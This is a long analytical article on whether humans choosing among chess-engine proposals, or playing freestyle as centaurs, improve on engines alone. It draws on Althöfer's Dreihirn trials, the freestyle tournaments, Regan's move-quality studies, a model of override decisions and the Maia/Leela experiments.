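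In the 1999 discussion, Blass suggested replacing the coin with the person and playing the same engine again. He proposed a match between the team and Fritz alone, and a comparison of their results against other programs. Althöfer replied that he was sure Fritz alone was not better. He wrote that Computerschach & Spiele had proposed such a match a year earlier, and that he had accepted and sent a concrete offer, but that the magazine never responded.

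He would have entered List-3-Hirn, and expected to win by about 6 to 2. That score corresponds to a difference of 191 points, so his forecast was consistent with his claim. But even a 6–2 win could have been due to List-3-Hirn's additional programs. The victory over Zugzwang, the most similar match he did play, has the same weakness. Zugzwang was also not one of his own engines, so the result measures how the team compared with Zugzwang and isn't good evidence of how much the chooser added.

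### When the chooser is the stronger player

A person who is stronger than the engines plays worse when limited to the moves they propose. In the 1985 trial, Althöfer played roughly 200 points below his own level when he had to choose between two proposals from machines rated more than 400 points below him.

Althöfer's 20-proposal Go experiment of 2003 concerned the handicap of being limited to a program's proposals. Go programs were still weak at the time. *Computer-Aided Game Play and Computer Cheating* (Althöfer, 2018) reports that computer help caused few problems on Go servers until the programs improved drastically in the years before 2018. A list of 20 moves would include more than half of the legal moves in a typical chess position. A full-sized Go board has 361 points, so early in the game the list covers only a small part of the board, and a weak program can easily leave out the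 move a strong player wants. Althöfer's abstract does not quantify the handicap. His players wanted ways to interact with the program, which fits the turn in the Boldt game when neither machine displayed the winning rook move.

### A forum votes for Stockfish

Years after the last Dreihirn match, the 200 points came up again on TalkChess, a forum for people who write and test engines, in an argument over whether a person could still improve on the best programs. In *Humans are better at positional chess, Corr. chess proves it*, michiguel cited Althöfer's experiments as evidence that a team with two engines could. Another member, mwyoung, challenged him to prove it by choosing between the moves of the engines Stockfish and Chiron in a game against Houdini 3, a leading engine of the time. michiguel replied that the research already existed and a bet would be silly.

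So mwyoung set up a trial himself. Stockfish 2.3.1 would propose its two best moves, the members would vote for up to 24 hours, and the winning move would be played against Houdini 3. Stockfish had ten minutes per move and Houdini five. Mwyoung's daughter had picked the starting position at random from a standard test set. He estimated the team's rating at 3381 and Houdini's at 3286. The team's rating seems to include the 200 points that the trial was supposed to test, which would put Stockfish alone at 3181, about 100 points below Houdini.

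The first vote was between a king move that Stockfish scored at +0.08 and a small pawn move it scored at 0.00. Andrew Case, a member, said he would rather play something "silly" and push the g-pawn two squares. The rules did not allow it, though Stockfish's main line had White making the same push three moves later.

The voters could consult any program, including Houdini. If a majority had used Houdini to choose between Stockfish's moves, a win would not have shown that human judgement was worth anything. Stockfish's extra thinking time could also have explained a win. The opening discussion contains no result, and a single game could not have confirmed or refuted a gain of 200 points. In michiguel's view, the trial would "prove nothing" but be a lot of fun, and it had little to do with Dreihirn.

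Case objected to the restriction. He believed that a good player with an engine was better than the engine alone, but thought a fair test would have to let the human enter their own moves. mwyoung answered that he was testing only Althöfer's format.

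## Did humans with engines beat engines alone in open tournaments?

Case wanted the human to be free to enter their own moves. By then, players had been competing that way for well over a decade, first in Advanced Chess. From 2005, large online freestyle tournaments let people, engines and teams enter and use any help they liked. Some entrants left an engine to play unattended, so centaurs and unaided engines competed in the same events, in far larger numbers than in any Dreihirn trial.

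### How a centaur decides on a move

A centaur often runs two or more engines on the same position. If the engines choose the same move and the position looks quiet, the person plays it to save time. If they choose different moves, or score several about equally, the person enters one of the moves and the likely replies, then runs the engines from the resulting position. The engines no longer search alternatives to the moves already entered, so they search further along that line. The person repeats this for the other candidates, compares the new scores and decides.

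Marginal Revolution described the human's part as only deciding which program to follow. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed that tournament, adds that the person can decide how long to think, switch an engine between one line and several, and apply knowledge of chess structures (Nickel, 2014).

A game from the ninth round of his tournament shows what probing a line can achieve. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could either move a rook to a4, allowing White to exchange queens, or continue his attack with a queen check on h4. Several engines scored both moves at or near zero, meaning a draw. Günes trusted them, played the rook move and reached an equal endgame. The check would have won, but only because Black could then push a pawn instead of saving a rook, a sacrifice that would have worked about ten moves later.

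Nickel tested how long engines needed to find the check. Houdini 4 searched for 80 minutes before it first ranked the check as the best move, and it then put Black only 0.07 of a pawn ahead. Stockfish needed three minutes. When Nickel entered the check and the next three moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute, and half a minute later it put Black more than two pawns ahead. Each player had 90 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move, so Günes had time to do the same. His opponent, William Fuller, saw his copy of Komodo examining the check while Günes was thinking, and pointed the move out after the game.

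In a selection format, Günes could have played the check only if an engine had proposed it, and he might have been unable to have an engine analyse that line. A centaur can play any legal move and direct the engines' analysis. In freestyle chess, a centaur also chooses the programs, computers and opening preparation, and a team can include several humans. All of this can improve the result, so a centaur's victory is weaker evidence of the value of human choices among proposed moves than a Dreihirn victory is.

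### Two centaurs at León

Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first Advanced Chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had a computer with the engine Fritz 5 and the database program ChessBase 7.0, but they could consult the database in only two of the six games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers.

Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. He also wrote that the games were far from perfect, because the players had little time to consult their computers. His explanation is plausible, but six games are weak evidence for it. A player expected to score 65 per cent, with 40 per cent of games drawn, would still fail to win almost a quarter of six-game matches.

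Both players at León had an engine, so the match could show only whether engines narrow the gap between two players, not whether Kasparov with Fritz was better than Fritz alone. The same is true of the later León events, three of which Viswanathan Anand won between 1999 and 2001 before losing to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

Althöfer (2000) describes a shuffle-chess match held at the University of Jena in August 2000, in which an "Advanced team" of a grandmaster and a slow computer played a program running alone on a fast computer. The team had slower hardware and shuffle chess ruled out opening preparation, so neither could have explained a win by the team. A loss would have been harder to interpret, because the grandmaster might have improved the slow computer's play by 100 points while the faster hardware improved the program's by 150. The abstract does not give the score, so only the match's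 design is useful here.

### Beating Hydra

The best-known opponent of centaurs was Hydra, a supercomputer built only for chess. In 2005 it beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½. Nickel played Hydra by correspondence, with engine help allowed, and won two games and drew one in games that ended the same year. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never exceeded 2128, far below Adams's.

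Three games prove little, because a player facing an equal opponent, with half the games drawn, scores 2½ or more out of three about 11 per cent of the time. The games also lasted many months, so Nickel could analyse critical lines for days, which nobody can do in a game of two or three hours.

Hydra also did badly in the first big freestyle tournament, which the website Playchess hosted in 2005. According to Kasparov, teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and Hydra was no match for a strong human with a fairly weak laptop. If he is right, the human added more strength than Hydra's better hardware did, which is the effect the Jena match was designed to detect. But he gives no scores, and an entry running on Hydra won the next tournament in the series.

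### The eight tournaments of 2005–2008

Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer held a freestyle tournament with very short games in August 2004. A larger series of eight events began the following year, with money from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and help from Computerschach & Spiele, the magazine that had published the first Dreihirn report. The series paid out a total of 132,000 euros. Time limits for each player ranged from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

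| Event | Winning entry | Behind it |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | ZackS | Two American amateurs |
| 2 | Zorchamp | Hydra, United Arab Emirates |
| 3 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, Hungary |
| 4 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek, Czech Republic |
| 5 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, Denmark |
| 6 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, Hungary |
| 7 | Ibermax | Anson Williams, England |
| 8 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, Italy |

The fields were large. Regan later collected about 850 performances of at least 100 moves from the series, or just over a hundred per event. Hardware ranged from ordinary laptops to Hydra, and by 2007 a computer with a four-core Intel processor counted as good equipment.

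Nickel writes that people hotly debated at the time whether centaurs were better than engines alone. He says centaurs did better overall, though engines had some spectacular successes and drew many games, especially with White. Hydra's victory in the second event was presumably one of those successes. Nickel gives no tally of games between the two groups for these years.

He reports that centaurs had a clearer advantage in round robins, where everyone plays everyone, than in open tournaments, where players learn late whom they will face. He attributes this to preparation, since a centaur who knows the next opponent in advance can study that opponent's openings and analyse critical positions before the game. Part of the human contribution was therefore preparation, which a human who only chooses among the computer's proposed moves cannot provide.

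### A count from 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 is the only large event with a published score of centaurs (humans with engines) against engines alone. Thirty invited players each played one another once on the InfinityChess server, for $20,000 in prizes. In each round, they could play as centaurs or let an engine play alone with a prepared opening book. Sixteen players always played as centaurs, nine mostly did, three usually let an engine play alone, and two always did.

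After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unaided engines and led 53½ to 42½. Nickel's results for each engine sum to these totals.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
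| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points. But centaurs had White, which has an advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. If the colours had been evenly divided, they would have scored about 54 per cent, a lead of 31 rating points over the engines. Chance could shift that lead by about 40 points either way, so the result slightly favours the centaurs but is also compatible with no advantage.

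Centaurs scored 20 of their 24 wins with White, and Nickel concluded that they were mainly exploiting advantages from the opening. The wins alone are not enough to establish this, because the engines also did better with White. Centaurs won 37 per cent of their games with White, and the engines won 21 per cent of theirs against centaurs playing Black. These results are equally consistent with centaurs attacking better as White and with centaurs being slightly better all round.

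The preparation of Alvin Alcala, who finished second under the name Maximus, is direct evidence that openings were important. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, he bought two computers to refine his opening book and tested it in engine tournaments. He considered predictability a weakness of engines. In the fifth round, Fuller had beaten Akhtar, an entry that played automatically, in the French Defence. Alcala prepared for the same opening and chose a line that he thought gave him more chances to win against an engine. A person operating Akhtar could have switched to another opening.

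The centaurs' whole lead came from their games with Stockfish and Houdini. They broke even with Cryptic, a private engine that two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on computers with far more processor cores than most other participants had. Thirty games are too few to show that Cryptic was a tougher opponent than Stockfish, but the result fits the suspicion that some centaurs were beating engines that ran on weaker hardware. Most participants used two computers for analysis, and Nickel lists extra machines among a centaur's advantages.

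He also lists the centaur's disadvantages. The human spends time operating the programs and can enter the wrong move or misread a score. An unattended engine plays its opening moves instantly and gains 15 seconds on its clock for each. It also calculates during the opponent's turn, so if the opponent plays the move it predicted, it can reply at once from a deep search. Any benefit from human choices must make up for these losses.

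The participants also did not divide neatly into humans with engines and engines alone, because nine of them sent in an engine only as a substitute when they had other obligations. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) reports that missed games and rounds played by a stand-alone engine affected the standings. Molina, who took part, thought that the play was of the highest quality 95 per cent of the time but that nobody should overlook the other 5 per cent. He considered beating the players at the bottom of the table necessary for a high place, and he had repeatedly failed to do it.

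Intagrand, a team led by Anson Williams, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Maximus finished a point behind. In 2017 the same server held another freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, with $20,000 in prizes. An engine called Zor won, and the best centaur came third.

### Did the centaurs play better moves?

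A tournament score depends partly on luck and on the player's opponents. Regan's method, described earlier, rates the moves instead. Regan, Biswas and Zhou applied it in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014) to the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth tournaments of the 2005–2008 series and, for comparison, to 84 games between seven leading engines from the same period. They used Rybka 3 to evaluate all of these games and another 90 from a 2013 engine championship.

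| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

Over all moves, the finalists played 121 points better than the engines of their time. But the engines' games were much longer, and when Regan and colleagues excluded every move after the 60th, the gap shrank to 56 points. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, still more than chance would usually produce, but the long endgames accounted for over half of the original difference.

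The remaining 56 points need not come from human judgement. Each engine in the comparison ran on a single processor core, while freestyle teams could use four-core processors and several computers. The earlier Stockfish test showed that extra processing power alone can add more than 56 points. The engines had about one and a half to two and a half times as much time over 60 moves, which offsets some of the teams' hardware advantage. The finalists were also the ten best teams from a much larger field.

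The method's bias towards moves like Rybka 3's matters here because many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. The finalists' ratings are also in a range where the method no longer distinguishes well between players.

Regan had already tried to remove the first problem in a larger 2013 study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which used the then-new Stockfish 4. Stockfish had not existed under that name at the time of the tournaments. He compared all 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move. They did "not quite break even" with the engines on how much value their moves lost on average, by Stockfish's evaluation. The engines led on this second measure because of a set of matches with very long thinking times.

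A finding from the 2014 paper helps reconcile the two results. Regan and colleagues measured how forcing the games were, meaning how often one move stood out from the rest. They calculated that a hypothetical player rated 3050 would agree with the judging engine on 65.7 per cent of the moves in the freestyle positions, up to move 60, but on only 62.2 per cent in the engines' games. The same player would therefore match the judging engine more often in freestyle chess without playing any better. This probably explains some of the centaurs' lead on the first measure, and it makes the average loss per move the better guide.

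Even with engines available, people steered games towards early crises with few reasonable moves, while engines playing each other kept more options open. A chooser with this habit would have fewer sensible moves to choose from on later turns.

Regan and colleagues concluded that engines alone had caught up with human-engine teams by 2013. Their ratings for the play in that year's engine championship and in the 2007–08 freestyle finals were too close to tell apart. In a footnote on the 2014 Freestyle Battle, they report preliminary results that humans again made the games more forcing but did not clearly improve on the quality of current engines playing alone.

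### Kasparov's "better process"

The two amateurs who won the first tournament ran three computers at once. Kasparov thought their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions outweighed both the grandmasters' chess understanding and other entrants' greater computing power. Writers on technology still repeat his summary: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that the same combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

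The amateurs' victory is reasonable evidence that strength in ordinary chess counted for less than people expected, but one tournament does not show what counted for more. If a hundred equally good teams entered and five of them had grandmasters, amateurs would win 95 times out of 100. Their victory is surprising only if grandmaster teams should have been much stronger than the others.

One possible explanation for the win is process. Another is the third computer, which can run a different program or search a different line, but would also help an engine playing without a human. Kasparov says other entrants had more computing power, so hardware cannot explain everything, but he does not report what each team used. Opening preparation is harder to separate from process, because a team that works hard at one is likely to work hard at the other. Preparation may still win games before anyone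 has to coach an engine.

The amateurs who did well in freestyle chess were also self-selected, and many had spent years learning what engines do badly. They were weak only compared with grandmasters. Behavioral Scientist puts the typical top team member at about the level of a strong club player, with hundreds or thousands of hours of chess experience. A casual player who copied the winners' method could not expect the same result.

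The later tournaments are better evidence for Kasparov's view than the tournament he cites. Williams won the seventh event and an Advanced Chess tournament in Benidorm in 2007, and led the winning team in 2014, when Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo had replaced Rybka as the leading programs. Alcala won freestyle cups on another server in 2011 and 2013 before finishing second in the Battle. Uwe Märtens was second in the eighth event and third in 2014. Luck does not explain such repeated success, but the winners may also have had better opening books and faster computers throughout. Rajlich, who won twice, programmed Rybka and may have had versions that nobody else could use.

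A proper test of process would give every team the same programs, computers and opening book, and would also enter that system playing unattended. At León the players had equal equipment, but no unattended engine took part. Unattended engines did play in the freestyle tournaments, where everyone brought their own equipment.

### Did grandmasters interfere too much?

If strong players did poorly in freestyle chess, overconfidence may be the reason. *Don't Touch the Computer*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, claims that confident grandmasters interfered too often with a superior machine, while the best freestyle players overruled theirs only "a handful of times a game". The article draws on *Average Is Over*, a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen, and gives no counts of overrides for either group.

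In an experiment outside chess, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well business students would do, after showing them that an algorithm was generally much better at it. Most participants still relied on their own predictions and lost money as a result. The researchers thought that people noticed the algorithm's silly mistakes more than their own. A grandmaster who has seen an engine misjudge an endgame might react the same way, but these participants were not experts and, unlike a player working with an engine, could not examine the algorithm's reasoning.

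Nickel explains the grandmasters' poor results differently. He calls the chess masters of the early years "somewhat computer-illiterate" and says that by 2014 they had learned a lot about handling hardware and software. If he is right, the grandmasters might have overridden the engine at the right moments and still lost because they let it search too briefly or used the wrong settings.

To find out whether the grandmasters overrode their engines too often, we would need records like Althöfer's of the Boldt game for a few dozen freestyle games by grandmasters and by the regular winners. For each override, the records should show what the engine displayed when the player decided, how much worse it rated the chosen move, and whether a deeper search later supported the player's choice. A count of overrides would not be enough, because an override between nearly equal moves does no harm.

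Günes made the opposite mistake. His engines rated a winning check and a move that led to a draw equally, and Nickel judged that Günes had "too much faith in the engines".

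## When can a weaker chooser make a stronger engine play better?

Whether overriding the engine helps depends mostly on how often the engine is right on the turns where the human has a choice to make. Günes should have overridden his engines but did not, while the grandmasters in the early freestyle tournaments may have overridden theirs too often.

### The record the chooser has to beat

Suppose a team has a main engine, which the chooser follows by default, and a second engine. The two engines propose different moves on n turns per game. Assume that on each of these turns, one move gives an expected score d points higher than the other. The main engine proposes the better move in a share p of these turns, and the chooser picks the better move in a share q.

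A team that always follows the main engine goes wrong on n·(1 − p) turns, which costs it n·(1 − p)·d points compared with perfect choices. The chooser's mistakes cost n·(1 − q)·d. The difference is what the chooser adds:

gain = n·d·(q − p).

The formula does not include the chooser's playing strength. A person who would lose every game to the main engine still improves the team if q is greater than p. They only have to be right more often than the engine on the disagreements, where they compare two moves instead of searching through 30 or 40.

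In an invented example, n is 20, d is 0.05 and the chooser is right three times out of four (q = 0.75). The opponent is as strong as the main engine, so a team that never overrides that engine scores 0.50.

| p | Gain | Expected score | Elo difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.75 | +191 |
| 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.55 | +35 |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −147 |

The same person, choosing equally well, makes one team 191 points stronger and another 147 points weaker.

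The first row describes two equally strong engines, each of which is right in half of their disagreements. Dreihirn was usually close to this. Althöfer's engines agreed on about 60 per cent of turns, which leaves about 20 disagreements in a game of 50 moves. To gain the 200 points he claimed, he would have had to pick the better move in about 76 per cent of disagreements if each was worth 0.05, or 63 per cent if each was worth 0.1.

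A chooser can still help when the second engine is somewhat weaker. In 1989 Althöfer's engines were rated 1960 and 2090. With the same n and d, that difference implies the stronger one was right in about 59 per cent of disagreements, so a chooser still had many chances to correct it. A value like 0.95 is more likely when the second engine is far weaker, or when both moves come from one strong engine in k-best mode, which has already ranked the second move lower.

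The formula also predicts that if a coin chooses between the engines' moves (q = 0.5), the team will play at a level halfway between its two engines, or at the same level as both if they are equal. Althöfer's 1988 coin experiment fits this prediction, as does a test in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025). *Modeling the Centaur* paired a chess network trained on human games with one that had learned only by playing itself. Under the Dreihirn rule, a "manager" chose whenever the networks disagreed. A manager that chose at random scored between the two networks.

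### What a weaker player may know

In *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support*, Althöfer gives two reasons for Dreihirn's success, and both are reasons why q could exceed p. The first is the division of labour he had wanted from the start, in which he did the planning and the engines handled the tactics. He eventually stopped looking for his own moves and was relieved that he could not overrule the machines, because this let him concentrate entirely on planning.

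The second is that a person can take the opponent into account. Against humans, Althöfer often followed grandmaster David Bronstein's maxim, "Don't solve problems, but create them", and aimed for complicated positions in which people make mistakes. Against computers, he looked for quiet positions. Since d measures expected score against the actual opponent, a move can be better even if a perfect opponent would refute it.

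Neither reason guarantees good results. In the Boldt game, Althöfer chose a knight move that lost at once over a queen move that would have left the position unclear. A chooser's sense of planning, the first reason, also helps less when the engines' own evaluation already favours the right plan. Lipton and Regan, in *Playing Chess With the Devil*, mention a freestyle player who had won three tournaments without a chess rating, so skill at choosing can evidently develop separately from skill at playing.

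### Where the addition breaks down

Adding gains across moves is an approximation. With p = 0.95 in the example, it gives a team that always follows the second engine a loss of 0.90 points and an expected score of −0.40, which is impossible. Once a position is nearly lost, further mistakes barely lower the expected score, so d shrinks as the game becomes one-sided. Each choice also affects which positions come up later and how many disagreements they produce. The Elo figures in the table are therefore illustrations, but the condition that q must exceed p does not depend on them.

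The value of a move also depends on who plays the rest of the game. A sacrifice that wins only if five exact moves follow is a poor choice for a team that will miss one of them, even if a stronger engine would find all five. Shoresh and Loewenstein also used a strong version of Stockfish as the manager of their two networks, and it evaluated each proposal as if it would play all the later moves itself. They suspect that this limited how much Stockfish could help, because the weaker networks had to find those moves.

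### Why rare overrides can pay

The assumption that all disagreements are worth the same is unrealistic. Many are between moves of almost equal value, and a few decide the game. Let dB be the average gap when the second engine's move is better, and dA the average gap when the main engine's move is better. The chooser overrides the main engine at a rate r when doing so is right and at a rate f when it is wrong. Per disagreement,

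gain = (1 − p)·r·dB − p·f·dA.

The first term is what the chooser earns by correcting the main engine's mistakes, and the second is the cost of replacing its good moves. If both gaps equal d, the expression reduces to d·(q − p), as before. The gain is positive when

r/f > [p/(1 − p)]·(dA/dB).

When the main engine is right in 95 per cent of disagreements and the gaps are equal, the chooser must be 19 times as likely to override the engine when it is wrong as when it is right. The chooser in the example has r = 0.75 and f = 0.25, a ratio of only 3. In 100 disagreements, this chooser corrects about 4 of the engine's 5 mistakes but rejects about 24 of its 95 good moves. Only one override in seven is right, although the chooser judges three quarters of positions correctly.

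A more selective chooser can do better despite correcting fewer mistakes. In the next table, p is still 0.95 and n is still 20, but the engine's mistakes are assumed to be serious (dB = 0.30) and wrong overrides minor (dA = 0.05). The selective chooser has r = 0.5 and f = 0.02, and the one who overrides more often has r = 0.75 and f = 0.25.

| Per game | Selective chooser | Frequent chooser |
|---|---:|---:|
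| Right overrides | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Wrong overrides | 0.38 | 4.75 |
| Points gained | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Points lost | 0.019 | 0.238 |
| Net gain | +0.131 | −0.013 |
| Elo difference against an equal opponent | +93 | −9 |

A weaker chooser can improve a stronger engine's play by overriding it less than once a game, and only on strong evidence, such as a type of position that they know this engine misjudges. With a lower standard of evidence, they would catch a few more of the engine's mistakes, but each additional override would be less likely to be right. A chooser who overrides often can therefore catch more mistakes and still weaken the team. Choosers should override only when they expect to gain more on average than they lose.

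An f of 0.02 is hard to achieve, however, because the chooser must keep the engine's move in 49 out of 50 cases where it is right, including those where the other move looks more natural to a human. At p = 0.95, a person who cannot tell strong evidence from weak will do best by never overriding the engine.

A comparison by Shoresh and Loewenstein gives some experimental support for the idea that the weaker team member's valuable contributions are rare. They built an approximate oracle, a manager with information that no real chooser has. Whenever the team members disagreed, it played out both moves to the end of the game, using the actual opponent and the stronger member, and chose the move with the better result. It picked the weaker member's move less often than the other managers did, yet its teams scored highest. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker member contributes through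 a few high-impact decisions, which are hard to find because they are rare. They also note that the oracle may have favoured the stronger member because that member played out both continuations.

An organisation can discourage casual overrides by making each one take a little effort. Althöfer describes software that the German railway company was introducing around 2000, which proposed decisions to station managers, such as not holding train Y for the late train X. A manager could overrule it but then had to write a short explanation. This requirement should reduce f more than r if people with good reasons are more willing to write them down. It could also deter a manager who is right but cannot put the reason into words or has no time to type.

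### What a longer list changes

Adding a move to the list cannot make the best available choice worse or the worst one better. Suppose the engine's top four moves, in the order it ranks them, have true expected scores of 0.50, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.30, so the first two are in the wrong order.

| Moves on the list | Best choice | Worst choice | Average of a random choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
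| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.448 |

A perfect chooser would improve on the engine's first choice here by picking the second move, and the other two would do no harm. A random chooser already does worse with three moves to pick from than with only the engine's first choice. In another position, the best move might be fourth on the list or missing from it. Longer lists therefore suit people who seldom pick bad moves, especially those stronger than the engine.

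In k-best mode, Stockfish lost 97 points in fast games with two lines, which would lower its expected score against an equal opponent from 0.50 to 0.36. An engine in this mode offers two different moves on almost every turn, so n is about 40 in a 40-move game. With d = 0.05, q would have to exceed p by about 7 percentage points to make up for that loss, and p is already high.

Althöfer wanted programs to drop near-duplicates, because their d is close to zero and even perfect choice between them gains almost nothing. He and Walter Wenzel studied a version of this remedy for optimisation problems in general, in which the user sets how far apart the program's solutions must be. A larger distance brings more variety but may force the program to leave out the second-best solution and include a worse one.

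Althöfer illustrates a useful list with a route planner that offered three ways to drive from Jena to Magdeburg. The first, on the motorways, was 194 kilometres long and took 2 hours 37 minutes. The second took seven minutes more but was 35 kilometres shorter and used different roads. The third was mostly the first route with a shortcut. A driver who wants to save fuel has a reason to take the second, but the program cannot take this into account unless the driver enters it. A chess player can have similar reasons for preferring one sound plan to another, but they improve the result only if the plan suits the position or the opponent.

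### When engines make the same mistakes

A chooser with two engines can correct one engine's mistake only if the other avoids it. Suppose each engine picks an inferior move on 10 per cent of turns, so the main engine makes five mistakes on average in a 50-move game. If the engines' mistakes are independent, the second engine offers a better move for an average of 4.5 of those five. If the engines share 80 per cent of their mistakes, the chooser can correct only one of the five.

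The engines are equally strong, so p is 0.5 in both cases and the problem is not visible from p alone. However, the number of disagreements that matter falls from nine per game to two. With d = 0.05 and q = 0.75, this reduces the gain from about 80 Elo points to 17. When both engines err in the same position, they may propose the same bad move, which a Dreihirn chooser then has to play, or two different bad moves.

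A second engine that makes different mistakes from the first can therefore be more useful than one that is slightly stronger. Two versions of one program, or two networks trained on the same games, probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a move is good than agreement between unrelated programs. One of Althöfer's conditions for his approach is that the proposals come either from independent programs or from a single program that produces clearly different ones.

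A majority vote among engines has the same weakness. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote is right more often than the individual voters if each is right more than half the time and they err independently. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that voting fails when some voters are right less than half the time, so it does not suit teams of very unequal members. It also needs at least three voters, because two engines that disagree tie.

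### Lipton and Regan's puzzles

A chooser with no feel for chess positions can also catch a program's mistakes by making the program check itself. Lipton at first doubted that weak players could help strong computers, because preferring one program's move means declaring the other program wrong. He and Regan turned the problem into a series of logic puzzles in which every game ends in a win or a loss.

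In the first, Alice has a program X that turns a win into a loss in a single position, which she cannot locate. Lipton and Regan show that she can still play perfectly. For each legal move, she has X play the rest of the game against itself. She plays X's recommended move if its test game is a win for her or if every test game is a loss. If its test game is a loss but another move's is a win, she plays the other move. Lipton and Regan call this pattern of results an "error signature".

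Switching could be wrong only if the new move actually loses while another move wins. In that case, X must have made a mistake in the test game that made the new move look winning. The recommended move lost its test game, so either it is a bad move and X was mistaken to recommend it, or it is a good move and X made a mistake in that game. Both cases require a second mistake, which the puzzle rules out. (Even if both games reach the position where X errs, that one mistake cannot turn a win into a loss in one game and a loss into a win in the other.) By the same reasoning, Alice is also safe when she follows the recommendation.

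The method requires one test game per legal move. With 35 legal moves and 80 half-moves left in each game, the program has to make 2,800 moves for a single decision.

Even two faulty positions make Alice's task harder. If one can arise from the other through correct play, Alice can look for the error signature at every position along the test game, so the work grows with the square of the game's length. Lipton and Regan say only that they "think" this works. If the faulty positions lie after different moves, a false loss in one test game and a false win in another can make her switch from a good move to a bad one.

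In the third puzzle, Alice has a second program, Y. One of the two programs is perfect and the other can make up to two mistakes, both along the same line of play, but she does not know which is which. Suppose she has two legal moves and runs both programs after each. If both programs win after a move, she plays it, because one of those results comes from the perfect program. If both lose after a move, she plays the other one. The programs' results cannot differ for both moves, because the faulty program would then have made mistakes on two separate lines. Lipton and Regan had no solution without the assumption that the mistakes lie on one line.

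Regan (2015) announced a more general theorem, from his work with Lipton, in *Games With Oracles That Lie*. If a program makes at most k mistakes in all the play that can follow from a position, and that play lasts at most h moves, a procedure can use the program to play perfectly from there. Its running time grows exponentially with both k and h. With two programs that make at most k mistakes between them, the procedure can pit them against each other, and the time grows only in proportion to h^k. For h = 80, h^k is 6,400 with two mistakes and about 3.3 billion with five.

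The puzzles therefore show that a team can be better than each of its members even if the chooser understands very little chess. They are weaker evidence about real engines, which have no known limit on their mistakes and may repeat the same one in thousands of similar positions. Alice's procedure is also entirely mechanical. A reader of *Playing Chess With the Devil* objected in the comments that a human with several programs should be compared with an algorithm that combines the same programs, because combining independent solutions is known to help by itself. In a selection format, Alice could switch only to moves on the list.

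## What do controlled experiments with modern chess networks show?

Althöfer's trials from 1985 to 1995 came to only 93 games, and he chose the moves in all of them. A program can play thousands of games under identical conditions. Several researchers have therefore replaced the human with a program that imitates one, and paired it with an engine that learned chess without any human games.

### Maia and Leela

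Maia is a neural network that predicts which move a human would play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions on Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. For any position, Maia gives every legal move a probability without searching ahead.

Weakening an ordinary engine doesn't make it play like a human, because it makes different mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 search depths, the stronger versions better predicted the moves of players at almost every level, even weak players they would easily beat. Each version of Maia, by contrast, best predicted the moves of players rated near those it had learned from.

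Maia still imitates human play only roughly. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier result in which it matched the human's move in 51.6 per cent of 884,049 positions from Lichess games. Their own successor to it, Maia-3, reached 57.1 per cent. A random pick among 30 or so legal moves would match the human's move about 3 per cent of the time, and no program could reach 100 per cent, because two players of equal strength often choose differently in the same position. The experiments below that use Maia as the human's substitute or partner all use the original version.

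Leela Chess Zero (Leela) learns by playing against itself. Its network starts out random. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move and a prediction of the game's result. A search uses both to explore the most promising moves, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network guides the search in the next round.

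With search, Leela is among the strongest engines in the world. Versions using Monroe and colleagues' network design won three online tournaments that included Stockfish. Without search, the same network played at roughly 2400 on their scale. Researchers can therefore adjust Leela's strength by using an older network or limiting the search.

### Who decides when Maia and Leela disagree?

Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the 1900-rated Maia with a Leela network of about the same strength, both playing without search. Under the Dreihirn rule, a manager chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11 searching one ply deep, taking both colours in each of 500 openings.

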